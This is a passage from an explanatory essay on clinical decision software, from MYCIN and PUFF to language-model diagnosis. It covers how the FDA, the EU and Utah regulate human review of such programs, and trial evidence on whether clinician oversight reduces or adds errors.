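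Some AI systems now choose their own questions, and Microsoft's did so very successfully in simulated consultations. This is evidence against Miller's view about how to choose the next question or test. It is weaker evidence about reading the patient, because the simulated patient had no reason to play down a symptom. *Intelligence without intuition*, a 2026 pilot study of physiotherapy for low-back pain, found weaknesses in how three models from 2025 read the patient. Raters noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro asked no further questions about the patient's experience and did not take account of the person's life. They thought DeepSeek-R1 treated the patient as a list of diagnostic targets. These criticisms are very close to Miller's, though the study is small and newer models may do better.

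### Learning from examples

*Knowledge Engineering* had already mentioned that programs might get round the bottleneck by learning from large collections of records. A machine may therefore be able to do a task that nobody can write down as rules.

Chess is the clearest case. Hubert Dreyfus argued that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, while computers could only search a rapidly growing number of possible moves, and he predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, explains why this prediction failed. A computer could win by looking a little further ahead and estimating the strength of the positions it reached, without searching to the end of the game. Later programs learned by playing millions of games against themselves. Kaplan's games suggest that Dreyfus may have been right about how grandmasters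 think, but that did not mean a machine had to think the same way to win.

Collins has changed his criticism accordingly. An expert system's rules stayed the same until somebody updated them, whereas systems that learn from text can keep up with a changing society. They can also come much closer to human socialisation, the process by which people absorb the practices of a group. Collins and Thorne now argue that language models depend on what people have already written, so they do badly with anything too new for people to have discussed.

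In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tested 20 models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap, which raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. The variant set the game after an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended swapping. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, in which case keeping the first box gives a 2/3 chance of getting one. One of the ten chose the open box because the goat was already visible.

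The result is amusing but not very strong. Collins and Thorne had explained the original puzzle to the people first, which would have made the apocalypse stand out as the change. They also discarded four of the 14 replies, including a bare "yes" and an unexplained "no", and the "yes" may well have come from someone who never thought about the goats. They expect models to solve the puzzle within a year or two, once people have written about it, and would attribute the success to that writing. A later success would therefore do little to settle whether the models had become better at reasoning.

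Collins and Thorne's more general claim, that models fail whenever the written record doesn't discuss a question, is too strong. CaBot's results on newer cases count against it. They also conclude that the intelligence is in the humans and not in the models. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* takes a similar but milder view, that such models reorganise information people have created and give others access to it. Neither description fits the ECG system that detects a tendency to atrial fibrillation in a normal-looking trace, since no cardiologist could have taught it the pattern, in words or otherwise.

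The argument is much stronger for knowledge that people exchange only in conversation. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they all decided not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the journal or the author. Hospital staff similarly know which outside laboratory's results to repeat and what a particular colleague means by "mild". Medical journals don't contain this knowledge, so a model trained on all of them would not learn it from them.

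Collins and Thorne accept that models may soon be able to learn from speech as well. They consider this dangerous because scientists control who joins their discussions, but nobody would similarly control everything a model heard. Hospital staff could decide which conversations to let a model hear, but they would still have to tell it whose opinion to trust.

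## Who answered for the result

Even a perfectly accurate program that contained everything its experts knew would have needed a physician to act on its advice. US states license people to practise medicine, so MYCIN could recommend gentamicin but only a licensed prescriber could order it. A physician also had to sign PUFF's drafts, even when no one had found anything to correct.

### An unsettled question for the courts

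Randolph Miller, who had helped to build INTERNIST-1, wrote *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* with a philosopher and a lawyer (Miller, Schaffner and Meisel, 1985). They asked when it is appropriate to use a medical program, who should use one, and what legal status a program has when it gives medical advice.

The legal status of consultation programs was hard to settle because the law treats services and products differently. A patient who sues a physician for malpractice normally has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, however, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. A consultation program gave advice, as a specialist does, but a company could sell copies of it, as it could sell pacemakers. There were no established standards for such programs. Courts seemed likely to apply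 negligence in most cases and to settle the rest one at a time.

If a physician had followed MYCIN's advice to give penicillin alone and the patient's organism was resistant, the court in a negligence case would have asked whether a reasonable physician might have done the same. The evaluators in the meningitis study split four to four over a prescription of this kind, so each side could probably have found experts to testify. MYCIN's good results might have helped the defence, but the physician would still have had to justify the decision.

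A patient could blame a physician for ignoring a program as well as for following it. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, warned that physicians might be liable for not using an available technology that reduced the risk to patients, even if few of their colleagues used it.

Professional ethics also favoured leaving the decision to a person. Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014), in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, argue that software should not overrule a human decision because specially trained people "remain, so far, best able" to provide health care. "So far" makes this partly a claim about performance, so the argument weakens wherever a program does better. Even then, accountability is a reason to leave the decision to a physician, because a licensing board can discipline physicians and patients can sue them, but neither can do much to a program.

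### "Competent human intervention"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had to decide which programs counted as devices. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* summarises the agency's 1987 draft policy, which exempted several kinds of software from registration and from having to notify the agency before sale. These included teaching programs, programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, and programs that gave an opportunity for "competent human intervention". For expert systems, according to *Genetic database software as medical devices*, such intervention meant that someone could use clinical judgment and experience to check the output before it affected anyone's health.

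Hospitals already expected physicians to review a program's output. Under the draft policy, that review could also exempt the program from FDA examination. MYCIN would presumably have been exempt, since a physician had to write the prescription. But the exemption required only that a physician have an opportunity to intervene, so it would have applied even if the physician accepted every recommendation without reading it.

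The FDA restated the policy in 1989. Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996) reports that the agency was rethinking its approach, and that software companies had not agreed on a response, partly because they knew so little about what it was considering. A consortium of health-information organisations wanted the FDA to exempt most clinical software and concentrate on high-risk systems that left people little chance to intervene, with hospitals and other local bodies overseeing the rest. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) says that medical software became much more common, varied and complex after 1989.

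### The Cures Act test

Congress wrote a version of the exemption into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Software that helps health professionals make decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
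3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

The last condition resembles the reason MYCIN's builders gave for adding explanations, but it depends on what the maker intends. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) points out that the software does not have to succeed in explaining itself. In practice, the FDA has usually had to accept a manufacturer's stated intended use, even when the manufacturer knew that people were using the product differently. Evans and Ossorio do see a limit, since a company that sold a pig and said it was intended to fly could not expect the FDA to believe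 it. Similarly, the agency could reject a claim of intent by showing that the software was too opaque for its intended users to understand.

In its first draft guidance on the Act, in 2017, the FDA interpreted the condition strictly, expecting the intended user to be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. A lung specialist using PUFF could have done so, but MYCIN's intended users, who were not infection specialists, mostly could not. Under this reading, a program could avoid regulation more easily if its users had little need for its expertise.

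The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding. It focuses on the information that the software and its labelling give the professional. They should identify the information the program needs, describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and show which of the patient's data are missing. A program based on a large language model can qualify if it gives professionals enough to review, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public briefing in March. This may be hard to establish, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer.

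The guidance also relaxed the FDA's approach to programs that give only one answer. The agency still interprets the Act as excluding from the device rules only software that offers options or information, not software that issues a specific diagnosis or directive. But if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce those rules. Several of its examples describe outputs that a professional should have "reviewed, revised, and finalized". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner presented the January revisions as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". They considered it unusual for the agency to make such changes without inviting public comment.

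### MYCIN and PUFF under the current rules

MYCIN would probably meet the FDA's rule about images and signals, because a person examined the stained organism and typed in that it was a gram-negative rod. The FDA treats individual test results of this kind as medical information.

The source of MYCIN's rules might cause more difficulty. The FDA expects medical knowledge in exempt software to come from well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines and published studies. Much of what MYCIN's experts told the programmers was standard medicine, but the certainty factors, such as the 0.6 in RULE036, were the experts' own estimates, which nobody could have looked up in a textbook.

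One of the FDA's examples, software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent time in hospital and previous antibiotics, is very close to MYCIN. The agency would not enforce the device rules against this software, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. MYCIN's evaluators often disagreed about which treatments were acceptable, so difficult cases would rarely meet this condition. Printing a ranked list of acceptable treatments would solve the problem.

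Urgency would be the biggest obstacle to exempting MYCIN from regulation as a device. The FDA does not expect a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also notes that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It therefore treats software that warns of sepsis or stroke as a device. MYCIN's advice on bacteremia and meningitis was just as urgent, and its WHY and HOW commands would not help a physician who had no time to type them. MYCIN would therefore probably be regulated, although the FDA decides such cases individually and does not treat every warning about the next 24 hours as time-critical.

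PUFF is harder to classify under the Cures Act, because its inputs could count as individual test results or as part of a signal. A forced vital capacity of 2.3 litres looks like an ordinary test result, which exempt software may use. But the laboratory's equipment obtained it by measuring a patient's breath, and the FDA does not exempt software that interprets the clinical meaning of a signal. PUFF also printed a specific diagnosis.

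An older rule suggests that PUFF would be regulated. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Diagnostic pulmonary-function interpretation calculator* (1982) covers any device that "interprets pulmonary study data to determine clinical significance of pulmonary-function values". This describes PUFF almost exactly, and the program had been in daily use for three years when the category was created. The FDA's *Product Classification* database still lists such products as Class II, the middle of three risk classes. Their makers have to submit a 510(k), a notification arguing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. PUFF's makers would probably have to submit one too. So would the makers of the ECG programs, since the guidance says that exempt software cannot analyse ECG waveforms.

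PUFF's users had the time and knowledge to check its drafts, but their review would probably not exempt it. QMR, the reference tool based on INTERNIST-1, would have a better chance of exemption. A physician typed in the findings, received a ranked list of possible diseases, and usually did not need to act within minutes. If QMR were exempt, the law would leave it to the physician to reject the many irrelevant suggestions.

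### A duty to oversee in Europe

In the United States, a professional's review can help keep software outside device regulation, but European law does not offer this exemption. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the EU's medical device rules put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa by default. The software moves to Class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. MYCIN would presumably be in Class III because a wrong decision about meningitis could be fatal, even though a physician made the final decision.

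The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty of human oversight for high-risk AI. According to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, the companies that provide such systems and the organisations that use them must assign qualified people to monitor the system, interpret its output and intervene when necessary. The system's design has to make this possible, for example by letting users pause or override it. The medical device regulation has no such specific duty. When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, it scheduled the high-risk rules to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year.

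The European duty demands more than the FDA's 1987 exemption because it makes someone responsible for ensuring that intervention is possible and that the person intervening is qualified. However, the device rules share the weakness Evans and Ossorio found in the Cures Act. The rules use the maker's intended purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives it, but the software's actual influence depends on how clinicians behave.

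### Diagnosis without a reader

Regulators have allowed some devices to operate without a clinician reviewing each result. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A primary care office can use it even if no one there can interpret the photographs. If the device detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another test in a year.

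This makes a person more likely to catch the device's wrong referrals than its wrong clearances, because a specialist will examine the patients it refers, but nobody has to look again at the photographs of those it clears. The FDA's authorisation therefore had to provide some of the assurance that would otherwise have come from a reviewing physician.

The AI Act study describes a more cautious system for prostate scans, which can rule out disease in some scans but sends uncertain ones for manual review. Users can also send a scan to a radiologist if the image is poor or the output does not seem to match it. PUFF had no equivalent, so the specialist had to read every draft. Sending only uncertain cases to a person saves a lot of work, provided the system is rarely both confident and wrong.

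### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further by letting programs issue prescriptions. It first allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions that doctors had written. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the state's medical licensing board protested that no one had consulted it and warned that the pilot put residents at risk. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list.

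On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history. The program scores the acne, chooses from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. To allow this, Utah suspended its requirement for a licensed prescriber. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot is limited to adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

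A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the program issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, according to HealthDay, a physician checks a sample of at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. Nolla must also report harmful reactions within 24 hours and tell the state how often its program agrees with the physicians.

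The first 100 patients can reveal common mistakes, but not rare ones. If the program made a serious error in 3% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 100 patients would be about 5%. With 500 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would have about the same chance of being missed. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had also tested the program on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could detect much rarer errors, depending on how closely the cases resemble the app's current users.

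The limited review is easier to defend for acne because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can reach a clinician if the treatment does not work. The same schedule would be reckless for MYCIN's patients, who could die before a physician reviewed the prescription. Requiring a physician every time also costs money. The app costs about $5 a month, while a typical visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, cited high prices, long waits and a shortage of health workers as reasons for the state's interest.

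Once the pilot reaches the sampling stage, physicians will mainly audit the program rather than finalise its prescriptions. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, although no person writes it.

### Protection or blame

The case for requiring review is that physicians often have information the program lacks, such as how a drug might affect a patient's other illnesses. Evans and Ossorio think Congress assumed that a physician's power to override software makes patients safer, and suspect that most patients would want their physician involved. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own. He said that if they did, they would have to meet the same high standards as people, and he doubted they could.

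The opposing view is that the physician's role can protect the software's maker more than it protects the patient. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a study of Australian law, finds that the clinician's independent judgement "helps to shield medical software developers from regulatory attention". Makers can gain similar protection in the United States, where software that qualifies for the Cures Act exemption avoids FDA review and the agency's usual system for reporting harm. FDA regulation also helps to establish that software is a product, so the exemption may make it harder for an injured patient to bring a product liability claim.

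Evans and Ossorio describe how a physician could be left responsible. A company labels its software for use only with independent review, even though the software's explanations are too opaque to review. A busy physician relies on the recommendation anyway. This is legal, but it is not the use on the label, and physicians are generally liable for injuries from such "off-label" use.

A signature does not prove that anyone reviewed a result, but that is not an argument against review itself. PUFF's specialist had time to compare the draft with the measurements and could change it. A non-specialist following MYCIN's advice had the authority to change the prescription but often lacked the knowledge to see that it needed changing. A clinician whose name appears on an acne prescription that no one has read has no chance to change it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, similarly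 considers nominal oversight insufficient if clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time to question the output or have too many recommendations to check.

Regulators could test whether review is possible before relying on it. Evans and Ossorio suggested that the FDA might require developers to show a program's output to a panel of doctors and ask whether it made sense to them. The current guidance mentions only that developers may need to do usability testing in some cases. When asked at the March briefing what kind of testing would show that professionals could review a program's recommendations independently, the FDA said it had no specific recommendations.

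## Whether a clinician's review improves the result

Rules that require a clinician to review a program's output are based on the assumption that the review removes more errors than it adds. If a program is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the reviewer corrects 6 of those errors but overturns 3 right answers, the number of errors falls from 10 to 7. The review is worth having, but errors would have fallen to 4 if the reviewer had left the right answers alone.

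In general,

errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

where e is the share of cases the program gets wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of right answers that the reviewer overturns. Here c is 6 out of 10, and w is 3 out of 90, or 1 in 30. The table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the program. It counts 1,000 cases to avoid fractions.

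| Program's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 50 | 30 | 32 | 52 |
| 20 | 12 | 33 | 41 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but a better program leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. Once the program's error rate falls below about 5.3%, this reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. Even with the original program, a weaker reviewer who corrected only 2 of its 10 errors and overturned 3 right answers would raise the total number of errors from 10 to 11.

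These calculations count all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. A physician's review may be worthwhile if it stops one fatal prescription, even if it also introduces several harmless errors.

Reviewers who rely too much on the program (automation bias) correct fewer of its errors. Others distrust its advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement (algorithm aversion), so they overturn more of its right answers.

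### Abdominal pain in Leeds

F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds built one of the earliest programs to outperform hospital doctors at diagnosing their own patients. It used Bayes' theorem to choose among seven explanations for sudden abdominal pain, including "non-specific" pain, for which doctors found no cause that needed surgery.

De Dombal's team tested the program during 1971 on 304 patients admitted to the General Infirmary at Leeds. A registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, examined each patient, and the team entered his findings into the program. The team withheld the program's answer from the treating doctors so that it could not influence them. The program's top-ranked diagnosis matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6% of cases, and the registrars were right in 77.0%.

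Surgeons performed more than 20 unnecessary operations and delayed six operations for appendicitis by more than eight hours. If they had followed the program exactly, they would have performed six unnecessary operations and delayed no operations for appendicitis.

De Dombal nevertheless called the program an aid and compared it to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor may disregard. Its 25 errors partly support this view. In eight of them, the patient had a condition outside the program's seven options, such as a ruptured spleen or a bleeding ovarian cyst, and in two more the doctors could not agree on which findings to enter. Only a person could have dealt with those ten cases. It is less clear that a doctor would have corrected the other 15 without also overturning some of the program's 279 right answers.

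The program did much worse in Scotland, where Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. Its accuracy was 48% to 59%, compared with 65% for the clinicians. An amended version did slightly better but was still less accurate than the clinicians. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. That seems too sweeping given the Leeds result, but a hospital could not rely on accuracy figures from elsewhere.

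### Forms, feedback and the computer's answer

The 1971 test compared doctors with a program. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), a much larger study, examined what happened when doctors could use the program. It followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British centres, comparing a baseline period before each hospital received the system with a test period afterwards.

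The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases during the baseline period and 65.3% during the test period. Among patients with appendicitis, the proportion whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The death rate also fell, from 1.20% to 0.92%, but this could have been due to chance.

The doctors had received more than a computer. They also had to record their findings on a structured form, and some received regular feedback on how often they had been right. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups with different combinations of these:

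| What the doctors had | Initial diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or more at every hospital |

The paper form alone accounted for 11 of the 19 percentage points that doctors gained with forms and a computer. But in their statistical analysis, Adams and colleagues credited forms and computers about equally. Feedback seems to have added a few points. Some of the improvement may also have come from making doctors commit to a diagnosis. A case with no initial diagnosis counted as an error, and the proportion of such cases fell from 14% to 2%.

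The program was right in 68.2% of the cases that staff ran through it, about as often as the doctors who had all three kinds of help. The comparison is rough, because doctors often skipped the computer when they thought the diagnosis was obvious, but it doesn't suggest that doctor and program together were much better than the program alone.

In another early trial, doctors' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% during five months of using the system, then fell back towards its old level when the computer feedback stopped. The improvement depended on continued feedback, which hospitals did not always provide. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, found that only two of the seven health districts in north-west England that had introduced the system on trial in 1987 still used it routinely after 12 months.

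### When the computer's reading is wrong

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) separated the effect of good advice from the effect of bad advice, which the abdominal-pain studies had not done. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, residents who were not heart specialists read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation.

On average, the computer's interpretations helped residents, who identified 48.9% of the findings correctly without them and 55.4% with them. Seeing the computer's answer raised their accuracy from 53.1% to 68.1% when the answer was right and lowered it from 56.7% to 48.3% when the answer was wrong, though this drop was not statistically significant.

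The residents made the same mistake as the computer 34.6% of the time when they could not see its answer and 67.7% of the time when they could, which is stronger evidence of automation bias. Yet they still missed almost a third of the findings that the computer had correctly identified for them, so they trusted it too much in some cases and too little in others.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the consequences for patients in Swedish primary care. Software built into the ECG machines had diagnosed atrial fibrillation, or the related disturbance atrial flutter, in 988 patients, and 89 of these diagnoses were false. Physicians left 36 of the 89 uncorrected. As a result, 12 patients unnecessarily received anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

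The physicians thus caught about 60% of the false diagnoses, the same share as the reviewer in the invented example. Their review helped the patients it spared from the drugs. Its overall value also depends on how many of the other 899 diagnoses they wrongly overturned, since an untreated patient with atrial fibrillation may have a stroke.

### Physicians with a language model

The current debate over whether a clinician's review helps began with a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which physicians worked through written cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Access to the model made no significant difference to their scores. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using it, according to epocrates. Physicians without it scored 74%. Those with access may have gained so little because they had little experience of writing prompts.

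Later trials were more encouraging. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians five cases that required decisions about tests and treatment. The physicians who could use GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the cases and scoring scheme of the 2024 trial but changed how physicians used the model. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, list the disagreements and criticise both. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own answers, and 43 saw it afterwards.

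Physicians scored 85% when the model analysed the case first and 82% when it did so second, compared with 75% using conventional references. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group. Because the model's score was about the same as in 2024, Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the new way of working. That is plausible, but the 75% came from the initial answers of physicians who then revised them after seeing the model's analysis, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

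In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after revision in 52 cases and fell in 12. Here the physician answered first and the model reviewed, the reverse of the invented example. The ratio was also better, at more than four improvements for every decline, compared with two corrections for every new error in the example.

The model was also less independent when it saw the physician's diagnoses first. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it had gone first. A physician might take this agreement as confirmation when the model was partly repeating his ideas. Hospitals could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer.

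A trial in Germany and Norway had a less encouraging result. In the trial, reported in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians diagnosed three rare conditions. Half of the physicians used Prof. Valmed, a language model approved for medical use in Europe, and were right in 33.3% of cases. The others used their ordinary resources and were right in 35.0%. The model alone also scored 33.3%.

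Before consulting the model, the first group had been right in only 22% of cases. With it, their accuracy rose to match the model's but did not exceed it, while their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%. The investigators found signs of substantial over-reliance on the model. Its users took 94 seconds per case instead of 206, but a faster diagnosis is not clearly better if confidence in it is unjustified. The study used only three cases, so the accuracy figures might be quite different for other diseases.

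### A program that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses AI Consult, a language model that checks clinicians' notes as they write them. The clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. If the model finds something that looks incorrect or harmful, it shows a red alert.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians with access to an AI decision-support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics.

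Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The uncertainty range for that estimate ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit, though it did make a large one unlikely.

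The officers' notes improved much more clearly. A panel of experts was more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the officer had used AI. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (Ranji, 2026), a response to a later essay on autonomous AI, cites medicine's long experience with quality improvement as a reason for caution. The Kenyan result is a good example of why, since better decisions on paper may have little measurable effect on patients, particularly in primary care, where most recover anyway.

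The officers also often disregarded good advice, which seems to have been a bigger problem here than automation bias. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's responses to red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%. Some of those decisions may have been better than they looked, because the officers had seen the patients and the panel had not, but this probably does not explain most of them.

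### Deciding which mammograms need two readers

Breast screening in Sweden already includes a form of review, because two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or a procedure in which AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* (2026), one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

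The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, but the result showed that screening with AI was not appreciably worse. Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise the rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

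This trial is some of the best evidence for any use of AI in medicine, because it was large, randomised and based on real patients. It is also evidence that most mammograms don't need a second human review. Because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, it does not show whether the first review is needed.

The AI's score directed the radiologists' attention to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. PUFF could not give similar guidance to the specialists who reviewed its drafts and accepted about 85% of them unchanged.

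### Reviewing a history that AI has taken

Reviewers of PUFF and the ECG programs could look at the measurements, but when a program interviews the patient, the reviewer has to rely on what it asked. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement with g-AMIE, a Google system that takes a patient's history by text chat but is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or medical advice. It writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A physician can read the full conversation and edit the drafts, then approve the message or arrange to speak to the patient.

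The trial used actors in 60 simulated consultations. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced physicians took histories and wrote drafts under the same restrictions. Independent physicians rated the approved decisions more highly when g-AMIE had prepared the case. Reviewing its work also took less time than physicians had needed for whole consultations in earlier research.

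The restrictions probably put the human participants at a disadvantage. Physicians do not usually interview patients without telling them anything, and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better at it than the physicians, possibly because they were more used to this kind of interview. The comparison shows that g-AMIE gave the reviewers better drafts than people did under these conditions, but not whether the reviewers improved g-AMIE's drafts.

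Vedadi and colleagues reproduce a note in which g-AMIE failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care. A physician could notice this from the transcript. But if g-AMIE had not asked about an important symptom, the physician would have to realise that the question was missing and contact the patient. Researchers have since tried an AMIE system with 100 real patients, who completed a chat up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The clinician could then question them again in person.

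### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability to catch errors may decline with routine use of AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

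The study was observational, so changes in workload or in which patients were examined without AI could explain part of the fall. But the endoscopists were experienced, and a drop of six percentage points within months is large enough to take seriously. The Polish endoscopists seem to have lost some of the skill they had before, whereas the doctors in the early abdominal-pain trial lost an improvement that the computer had given them.

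In the invented example, if the reviewer became less practised and corrected 3 errors instead of 6, but still overturned 3 right answers, the total would stay at 10 and the hospital would be paying for a review that achieved nothing. Agweyu and colleagues call for research into designs that encourage clinicians to keep reasoning for themselves. One possibility is to require clinicians to answer before they see the AI's answer, although physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial made better final decisions when they saw the AI's answer first. The method that best preserves skill may therefore not produce the best results today.

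### The same information, or more

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue in their essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026) that physicians' review of AI will soon make care worse. They say AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better at a task, they argue, adding a physician to correct it is likely to introduce more errors than it removes.

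Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI on their own. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI or the best clinicians. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in AI companies, but this doesn't discredit the studies, which other people conducted.

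John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Patients' preferences matter, but they are not evidence against the essay's claim about accuracy.

A better answer is that most of the evidence comes from written cases, a limitation that both the essay and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) note. In a written case, the physician and the AI read the same text, so the physician can contribute only judgement. If the AI's judgement is better, the physician will usually be wrong when they disagree. The table at the start of this section then applies, and increasingly so as the models improve. Everett and colleagues' trial used GPT-4 and the Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, and newer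 models have since overtaken both.

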